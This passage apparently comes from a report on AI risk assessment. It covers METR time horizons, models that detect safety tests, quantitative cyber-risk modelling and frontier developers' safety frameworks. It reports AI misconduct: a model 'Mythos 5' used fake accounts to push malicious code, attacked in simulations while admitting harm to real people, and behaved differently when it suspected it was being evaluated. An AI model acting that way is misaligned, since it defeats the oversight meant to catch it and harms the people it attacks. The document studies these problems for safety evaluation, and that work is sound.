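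METR's next update came in November. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks and open-ended ones that people have to grade. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

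The models did less well on tasks that needed judgement. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

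Outside analysts have checked how reliable the time horizon is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A company that writes "20 hours" into its safety rules should know that the figure is rather uncertain.

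There is also a large gap between test tasks and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a forecast of what a model will do in an office. The gap is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker can often check immediately whether an attempt worked, as METR's scoring program does.

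The main loss for safety is the simple argument that a model can't carry out an attack if it fails at the basic steps. Developers used to rely on this argument, but they can't use it once a model passes every test of those steps, even though the model may still be incapable of the attack. Testers respond with longer tasks, human graders and trials like the one in the virus laboratory, all of which are slow. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a test that takes six months to build will be used on models with a time horizon about three times as long as when the work began.

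### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In one of AISI's tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. AISI published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported the figure in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

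A model can suspect it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would, so *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates awareness (recognising a test) from invariance (behaving the same way regardless). Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found that awareness of a test seemed to influence a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, it's hard to know how much to discount a good test result.

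Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent runs. By the 3/n rule, this would normally support a failure rate below about 0.3%. But if the model considered the possibility of a test in 960 of those runs, and the developer can't show that this made no difference, only the other 40 clearly show how it behaves when it doesn't consider that possibility. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/40, or 7.5%. This is the most pessimistic reading, and the developer could justify a lower bound by showing that the model behaves the same way in both groups.

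Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in follow-up tests of the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Both explanations predict good behaviour in these tests, so running more of them won't settle the disagreement.

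Testers can try to make their tests more realistic, for example by giving the model believable data and software that responds as it would in real use. The heating firm has an advantage because it can test its assistant on real customer messages. Developers can also study the model's internal activity, as Anthropic did, and compare runs in which the model treats the situation as a possible test with runs in which it doesn't. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use, and by using AI agents to search for misbehaviour.

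Bad behaviour in a test deserves more weight than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real. A developer that dismisses bad results because the model "knew it was a test" would have to dismiss good results for the same reason.

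## Estimating likelihood and severity from the evidence

A developer that finds its model can solve 38 out of 100 hacking tasks still knows very little about how much harm to expect. The model might lead to one extra break-in a year or a thousand, depending on how many criminals would use it, whom they would attack and how well the victims defend themselves. The harm also depends on what each break-in costs. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) points out that it is currently difficult to tell whether a weak score means that a system is safe, or whether a strong one means that it is too dangerous.

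Analysts can use a quantitative risk model to connect the score to the harm. They split a harm scenario into steps, as in the bank's phishing table, and give each step a range of values instead of a single figure. They then combine the ranges twice, once assuming criminals have the AI model and once assuming they don't. The difference between the two results is the AI model's marginal risk.

### An invented cyber-extortion example

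Suppose a developer is worried about cyber-extortion, in which criminals break into a company's network and demand money. (All figures are invented.) Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, and 2% succeed without the model. With its help, 3% would succeed, which means 30 successes a year instead of 20. At $2 million each, the 10 extra successes would cost $20 million a year. If the developer's safeguards prevent 90% of them, the extra loss falls to $2 million a year.

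The developer isn't sure of any of these inputs. It thinks that each of the four below could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction:

| Input | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 333 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Extra successes per 100 attempts | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| Share of extra successes that safeguards fail to prevent | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| Loss per success | $0.67 million | $2 million | $6 million |
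| **Expected extra loss a year** | **About $25,000** | **$2 million** | **$162 million** |

The high answer is more than 6,000 times the low one, although no single input varies by more than a factor of nine.

The two extremes occur only if all four guesses are wrong by the full factor and in the same direction. Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to find a more realistic range. As *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) explains, each run draws one value for every input and calculates the outcome. Many runs show how often each outcome occurs.

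Suppose the developer is 90% confident in each factor-of-three range, treats the four errors as independent, and considers each input as likely to be twice its best estimate as half of it. A lognormal distribution fits these assumptions. With it, 90% of the runs fall between about $220,000 and $18 million. Half of them are above $2 million, but the average is about $4.9 million because a few very high results pull it up. Knowing one input exactly, such as the number of attempts, would only narrow the 90% range to between about $300,000 and $13 million.

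But the errors may well be related. If they always go in the same direction and by the same factor, the 90% range widens to the full $25,000 to $162 million. The developer would have about an 11% chance of exceeding a $10 million limit if the errors are unrelated and a 27% chance if they are fully linked. Most current risk models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Estimating the links takes a lot of work, because a risk model with five inputs has 10 pairs that might be linked and one with ten inputs has 45.

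The $2 million loss per success is also an average. Perhaps 99 victims out of 100 lose $500,000 and the other one loses $150 million. With one extra success a year, almost every year would look fairly harmless. Two measures from finance help describe such cases. The 95% "value at risk" is the most that victims would lose in the better 95% of years, which here is $500,000. The "expected shortfall" is the average loss in the worst 5% of years, here about $30 million. A developer worried about rare disasters should look at the expected shortfall.

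### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is one way to represent links between the steps. It is a diagram in which each node stands for an uncertain quantity and the arrows show which quantities depend on which.

For example, suppose an extortionist has to break in and then avoid detection, using an AI model that is equally likely to be strong or weak at hacking. The extortionist has a 60% chance of success at each step with a strong model and a 20% chance with a weak one. The average is 40% per step, so an analyst who treats the steps as independent would multiply 40% by 40% and get 16%. The correct answer is 20%, the average of 36% (with a strong model) and 4% (with a weak one). A network gives the right answer because both steps depend on the same node, the model's strength.

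Analysts can also update a network when they learn something new. If they discover that a criminal using the model has broken in, the chance that the model is strong rises from 50% to 75%. The chance that the criminal will also avoid detection then rises from 40% to 50%.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to judge whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a risk limit. The networks can include defenders' precautions as well as attackers' abilities. But a standard network can't contain loops, so it has trouble showing how attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Networks can also become unmanageable, because a node that depends on ten yes-or-no questions needs a separate probability for each of 1,024 combinations of answers.

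### SaferAI's models of cybercrime

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has made one of the first systematic attempts to build such risk models from real data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to nine kinds of attack. These range from an amateur diverting invoice payments with fake emails to a leading state's hackers stealing weapons designs, and include ransomware attacks on small and large firms and sabotage of electricity companies.

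Each risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. The researchers first estimated these for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. For ransomware attacks on small firms, they assumed 10 criminal groups, 200 attacks per group per year, a 6.4% success rate and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack, which gives $102 million in damage a year.

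The 6.4% comes from multiplying the attacker's chances of success at each step of the attack, such as getting into the network (60%), running malicious code there (50%) and spreading to other machines (65%). The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Each figure is the chance of success at that step if the attacker has succeeded at the one before.

Even this baseline is uncertain, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. One survey suggested that 56% of victims pay the ransom, but two other sources put the figure at about 30%, and the researchers used the lower figure. As a check, they calculated the income that the baseline implies for each gang member, which was about $210,000 a year before costs, and considered it plausible.

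They then estimated how much AI would change each number, using two sets of hacking tests. Cybench consists of contest puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For each step of the attack, they asked how likely a group would be to succeed if it had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. They asked similar questions about the number of groups, the number of attacks and the damage.

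The tests often matched the steps poorly. Neither test measured skill at negotiating a ransom, so the researchers used Cybench as a stand-in, partly because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well a criminal could encrypt the victim's files. Many of the experts found it hard to draw conclusions about negotiation from Cybench results.

The researchers also had to make a rough approximation to place a real AI on the difficulty scale. The best agent on BountyBench at the time had solved five tasks, which they had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. They treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

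### How the experts gave their numbers

No data directly connects a test score to a criminal's chance of success, so the researchers relied on expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical judgements from specialists. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited agreed to take part. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, how confident they were that the true value lay in that range, and their reasons.

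The experts first answered alone. Next, they discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Each expert then answered again in private. This order lets people learn from each other's reasons without copying whoever speaks first.

The discussion turned vague disagreements into specific ones. When the experts considered whether AI would bring more groups into ransomware, some argued that technical skill wasn't the main obstacle. Criminals who want to use an established gang's software need to be accepted as partners, and one gang, LockBit, had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could use old, publicly available ransomware code. An investigator could look into both claims much more easily than a disagreement about whether the risk is "medium" or "high".

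One scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, so the human experts covered only the attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When combined, the human estimates gave a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large, because small differences multiplied, as they do in the extortion example.

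Simulated experts are cheap and may improve, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the approach is circular, because a language model would be estimating the danger from language models. More capable models might also recognise the purpose of the exercise and bias their answers. For now, a company could reasonably use simulated experts to find the inputs that matter most and then ask people about those.

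### What the models found

AI at the level of late 2025 increased the estimated loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the amateur email fraud. An AI that could solve all the tasks in both tests would increase it further. The increases came mainly from more attackers in some scenarios and from more successful or more damaging attacks in others.

The estimated loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts suggested that an unreliable tool could slow down a skilled attacker, but they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline had. The baseline ranges included some very high values, so narrowing them lowered the average even where the AI had little effect. The lower estimates therefore don't show that AI makes spies less dangerous.

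The uncertainty was large throughout. With late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' 90% range for the number of groups attacking small firms was about 4 to 58, compared with a baseline of 10. The human experts' ranges widened as the AI became more capable, which is reasonable, since nobody had yet seen what such systems could do. All four factors contributed similar amounts of uncertainty, so the total would have remained uncertain even if any one of them had been known precisely.

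Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions but consider them useful for comparisons, such as finding which part of an attack AI helps most. Their assumptions that attackers can get around every safeguard and that defenders don't improve probably make the risk look too high. But the simulated experts' low estimates and the use of now-outdated AI models probably make it look too low. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

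### Calibration

An expert is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. A company can test this with questions whose answers it already knows or will soon learn, such as how many ransomware attacks the police recorded last quarter. If an expert answers 20 questions with ranges she is 90% sure of, about 18 of the ranges should contain the right answer. If only 10 do, her ranges are too narrow, and the company should widen them or give her estimates less weight.

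Some of SaferAI's nine experts may have had this problem. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to doubt it and give a wider range. The researchers measured how strongly each expert's distance from the group correlated with the width of their range, and the results ran from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert also estimated that an AI-assisted attacker would do three times worse than the baseline on one factor, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline figure. But agreement with the group shows only that the estimates are consistent, since all nine experts could be wrong.

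A company can't directly test whether its forecasts of catastrophes are well calibrated, because there are too few cases. Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and experts have done badly on them. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which most experts expected certain biological capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but o3 had already matched top virologists at troubleshooting.

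Halstead and Righetti's study had the same problem. They asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write "elite exploits", programs that can take over widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. The median answers ranged from 2029 to 2032. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote 181 working exploits for a set of flaws in Firefox, while an earlier model had written two in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable Mythos without safeguards would meet their definition.

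These errors are about when a capability will arrive, and they don't show that the same people misjudge how much damage it would do. In the biology survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. That fivefold increase could be about right even though the dates were badly wrong. Still, a company that plans its safeguards around experts' timelines should have those safeguards ready well before the median date.

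### When experts disagree

Experts may give different estimates because they have different scenarios in mind. One may picture a lone hacker and another a gang of ten, so the first step is to check that they are estimating the same thing. This is easier with narrow questions, which is a good reason to split the scenario into steps.

The second step is to find out whether the disagreement affects the decision. In the extortion example, suppose five experts estimate the extra successes per 100 attempts as 0.2, 0.5, 1, 1 and 6. The median is 1, which gives the $2 million loss after safeguards. With the highest estimate, the loss would be $12 million. The developer can leave the disagreement unresolved if its limit is $20 million. If its limit is $5 million, it needs to know why one expert said 6. That expert may have misread the question, or may be the only one who has seen criminals use the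 model.

Averaging the five numbers would give 1.74 and hide the split. SaferAI's researchers preserved it by picking one expert at random for each run of the simulation and using that expert's estimates for every factor. An expert who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. Mixing different experts' answers within a run would have cancelled out much of that pessimism and made extreme results look too rare.

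Another check is to estimate the total in more than one way. Halstead and Righetti did this for worms, malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, in this case destroying or encrypting data. Their risk model has only three inputs for each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the strongest states: whether the class could launch such a worm, whether anyone in it would want to, and how much damage the worm would do. Multiplying the first two gives the class's chance of attacking, p, and the chance that at least one class attacks is

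1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)

If two classes of attacker independently have a 10% and a 20% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance that at least one attacks is 28%. Adding the two chances would give 30%, because it double-counts the years in which both attack.

Survey respondents also estimated the total risk directly. If AI made elite exploits widely available, the median expert expected a 41% chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026, about 3.5 times the chance without that capability. The median superforecaster expected a 15% chance, three times the chance without it. The risk model implied $1 billion to $10 billion a year in extra damage from the first major worm. The medians were roughly consistent on the size of the risk, but respondents disagreed a lot about which attackers it would come from. The survey was also small. Its larger round had 21 people,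 only eight of them cybersecurity experts.

Comparing the two methods can reveal errors in either. A direct estimate can include factors the risk model leaves out, such as more criminals adopting a kind of attack once it proves profitable. But it may be little more than intuition. The median expert estimated that, without better AI, all such worms would cause about $15 billion in damage a year, and the median superforecaster estimated $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti found these figures implausible because they were about ten times what past attacks suggest. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* similarly combines historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events.

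Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping several risk models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. If the results differ, the company learns which assumption is responsible. Models with different results may still lead to the same decision. For example, two models could estimate the yearly loss at $1 million and $30 million but rank three safeguards in the same order.

### Numbers against verbal ratings

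Many people distrust such figures. "$2 million a year" looks like a measurement, and an executive may remember it and forget that the range goes up to $18 million. Halstead and Righetti accept that people tend to give numbers too much weight. Extra detail can make this worse. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that elaborate risk models are justified when the data is so poor. No one can check a catastrophe estimate the way an insurer checks a flood model against flood records.

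Numerical estimates are also easy to manipulate. A developer that wants a low estimate can reduce each of the four inputs in the extortion example by 30%. No single change would look suspicious, but together they would cut the estimate by about three-quarters, from $2 million to $480,000.

A verbal rating depends on the same guesses as a numerical estimate but leaves them unwritten. Two reviewers might both approve a rating of "low" when one has $200,000 in mind and the other $18 million, and never discover that they disagreed. A developer can understate the inputs just as easily with words, and this is much harder to catch. With numbers, an outsider can object that the developer assumed 1,000 attempts when police records suggest 5,000.

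This reply seems largely right, provided the company publishes the assumptions and the range along with the central figure. Words are still useful for describing how good the evidence is, and Halstead and Righetti recommend giving both numbers and words, as the UN's climate panel does. The developer could report an expected loss of about $2 million a year, with a plausible range from $200,000 to $18 million, and add that its confidence is low because nobody has good data on the number of attempts.

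How much precision the company needs depends on the decision. If it is choosing between safeguards, many of the uncertain inputs cancel out. Reducing the safeguards' failure rate from 10% to 5% halves the expected loss whether criminals make 300 attempts a year or 3,000. Comparing the loss with a limit is harder because every input matters. If the developer's limit is $5 million, its best estimate of $2 million is well below it, but the chance of exceeding the limit in the simulation is about one in four, even if the errors are unrelated. The developer should therefore add safeguards or get better evidence before it claims to be within the limit.

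## Writing danger thresholds and required safeguards into a company standard

The developer in the extortion example expects its model to cause $20 million a year in extra losses without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 90% of that. If it tolerates only $0.5 million a year, the remaining $2 million is four times its limit. A written standard should let its staff work this out before anyone debates the launch date.

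### From a tolerance to a required safeguard

Campos and colleagues, whose framework for frontier developers came up earlier, would build such a standard from two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how dangerous a system is, such as the number of hacking tasks it can solve. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests it blocks. The developer uses the risk indicator to estimate the loss without safeguards, and its tolerance then fixes how much of that loss the safeguards must prevent:

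required prevention = 1 − (tolerance ÷ unprotected loss)

Here that is 1 − (0.5 ÷ 20), or 97.5%. A more capable model needs stronger safeguards to stay within the same tolerance. (The figures are invented.)

| Hacking tasks solved, out of 100 | Unprotected loss a year | Share the safeguards must prevent | Share that may get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0.5 million | None | 100% |
| 30 | $5 million | 90% | 10% |
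| 38 | $20 million | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 50 | $100 million | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The later steps in the third column are larger than they look. Going from 97.5% to 99.5% means letting through only a fifth as much harm, which may take an entirely new safeguard.

The developer can now write a rule that someone else could check: if a model solves 38 of the tasks, the developer will not release it until tests show that the safeguards prevent at least 97.5% of the harm. If no available safeguard is that effective, the developer must delay the release. A company that sets thresholds without a tolerance cannot derive a figure like 97.5%, and it will be tempted to require whatever its existing safeguards achieve.

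An ordinary deployer can do the same calculation. The heating firm's carbon monoxide risk was $10,000 a month, so with a tolerance of $500 a month, its safeguards must prevent 95% of the loss. A good risk indicator for this firm is the number of customers who mention an alarm. If a cold winter doubles that number, the monthly loss without safeguards rises to $20,000, and the safeguards must prevent 97.5% of it, even if the model hasn't changed.

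### Checking that the safeguards are strong enough

No developer can directly observe the share of harm it prevents, so it has to use a stand-in. The obvious one, the share of harmful requests a filter blocks in a test, is misleading because criminals can retry. If a filter blocks 97.5% of harmful requests, a criminal who tries 50 different wordings, each with an independent 2.5% chance of getting through, will succeed at least once 72% of the time. The filter would therefore prevent less harm than the standard requires, even though it passed the test.

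Developers usually combine several safeguards. If a filter stops 90% of the harm and account bans stop 75% of what remains, 2.5% gets through, which just meets the requirement. But the criminals who get past the filter are probably more skilled, so they may also be better at avoiding bans. If the bans stop only 25% of the remaining harm, 7.5% gets through and the loss is $1.5 million, three times the limit. The developer therefore has to test the safeguards together. If 120 independent attempts to get past them all fail, the 3/n rule supports a leak rate below 2.5%, but only for attackers who behave like the testers.

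Filters and bans also do nothing against someone who has stolen the model. If there is a 1% chance each year of a theft that causes $20 million in losses, theft alone uses up $0.2 million of the tolerance. The other safeguards must then prevent 98.5% of the remaining losses to keep them within $0.3 million. So the standard needs a control indicator for security as well as one for misuse.

The $20 million is a rough estimate. If the true figure is $60 million, safeguards that prevent 97.5% of the loss leave $1.5 million, and the developer would have needed to prevent about 99.2%. The developer could instead calculate the requirement from a high estimate of the loss. The stronger safeguards would cost more, but a percentage based on the rough estimate has a good chance of being too low, even though it looks precise.

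### What the largest developers have written

None of the large developers' frameworks works quite like this. They describe dangerous abilities in words, describe safeguards in words, and leave out the tolerance that would connect them. The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025. (An earlier section listed the risks each company covers.)

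| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Four described abilities or uses | "High" and "Critical" levels in three areas | "Critical capability levels" in each area |
| Safeguards | A company plan beside a more demanding recommendation for the industry | Misuse safeguards and security controls at High; stronger ones at Critical | Security levels, plus a safety case before release |
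| Duty to stop | Delays in two scenarios that depend on rivals | No release at High without safeguards; a halt to development at Critical until it has specified suitable ones | No general release until a governance body accepts the safety case |
| Rivals | Sets the duties to delay | May loosen requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar protections |

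Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team developing a new weapon could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are only hundreds. Anthropic judges this against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the threshold doesn't rise as competitors' models improve. The other two thresholds cover models that automate research and models that could sabotage important work, for instance by corrupting the training of their successors.

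For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every developer should do, and the two can differ widely. At the higher weapons threshold, it recommends that developers have security roughly at "SL4", the second-highest of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to send governments advice on detecting such threats.

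OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High and Critical levels of capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI handles persuasion under other policies. According to an outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework did not specify safeguards for Critical models.

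That gap mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it was still developing. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, let the rest continue, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

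OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed eleven days later. The company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was Critical.

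OpenAI took these expensive precautions before it was sure that it had to, but it was writing the requirements while deciding whether it met them. In July 2026, an outsider could not have checked what OpenAI would do if a model became Critical, though the main purpose of a threshold is to make that check possible. OpenAI has promised to revise the framework.

Google DeepMind also requires stronger security for more dangerous models. Its threshold for automated research is a model that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Its framework treats the strongest protections as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they do little good if only one company adopts them.

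Under its 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if the company couldn't reduce the risk. A model that only matches a rival's may not meet this threshold because it enables nothing unique, so the threshold depends on what competitors' models can do. xAI's test-score thresholds are much easier to check than the other companies' thresholds but, as noted earlier, have little connection to the amount of harm.

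### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's original 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in some detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, and planned to fill them in as it learned what more capable models could do.

Anthropic's precise rules made small breaches visible. In October 2024, the company reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late. It also reported that its tests in one area weren't designed to show whether a model was below the next threshold by the sixfold margin its policy required. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. It had fair reasons, since rushing made the tests worse and nobody could reliably calculate the margin. But breaches are much harder to detect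 when a rule requires only an informal estimate.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to its models for the first time and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons scenario involved large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft by an employee. That may well be right, but a company's standard is worth less if the company can narrow it just as it takes effect.

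The much larger change came with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Until then the policy had been a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Anthropic gave three reasons for replacing it:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results were.
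- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. RAND had described its top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic deserves some credit for not defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet. Instead it kept the demanding requirements as recommendations for the industry and listed separately what it planned to do alone. It also began publishing risk reports, which the next section discusses, and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of dated goals. The company grades itself on these goals but explicitly doesn't treat them as hard commitments.

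One goal Anthropic set in February 2026 was to become better at finding ways around its own weapons filters than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company achieved this in October, ahead of its January 2027 target, with an automated system that it compared with the bounties it had run since April. Such a goal is useful because it has a deadline and a standard of comparison that Anthropic doesn't fully control, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

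### The charge of a broken promise

Many people took the rewrite as a broken promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, noted that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month. A company growing that fast is nearly always raising money, so the timing doesn't prove a motive.

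A different coincidence seems more telling. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that "confidently ruling out" one of its thresholds for automated research "is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that attached required safeguards to those thresholds. Anthropic says openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. A supporter could call that planning ahead, while a critic could say Anthropic removed a constraint just as it was about to apply.

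Holden Karnofsky defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He also conceded that it had been "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

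Karnofsky is right about the text, but his concession matters more. Employees, customers and legislators had good reason to treat a "public commitment" as firmer than a plan. The escape clause was also meant for a situation in which rivals were moving ahead without safeguards, which Anthropic acknowledged had not happened. So the critics have a fair complaint, although "broken promise" is a bit too strong for a commitment that Anthropic had reserved the right to withdraw.

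GovAI concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the roadmap and the risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

Later events in 2026 support both sides a little. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before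 using it in research to improve later models.

So Anthropic slowed down without a rule forcing it to, although Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". But because the company chose when to delay and for how long, nobody outside it could have objected if it had waited two weeks instead of six.

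A company that wants people to rely on its standard could make it harder to weaken. Anthropic's board must approve changes, in consultation with the trust that helps oversee the company, but Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Requiring 90 days' notice before loosening any safeguard, but not before tightening one, would add little burden and would give employees and outsiders time to object.

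### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic's policy now makes its firmest duties to delay conditional on what other developers do. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automated research. There are two cases:

- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
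- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that its own risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor merely introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't necessarily promise a delay.

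These conditions don't cover what is probably the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. The second condition is especially hard to meet. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors and is 90% sure that each is safe. If these judgements are independent, it can be only about 66% sure that all four are, which is hardly strong evidence. One secretive company could be enough to release Anthropic from the duty. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision entirely to its own judgement.

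OpenAI's clause, by contrast, allows the company to relax a requirement that would otherwise apply. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

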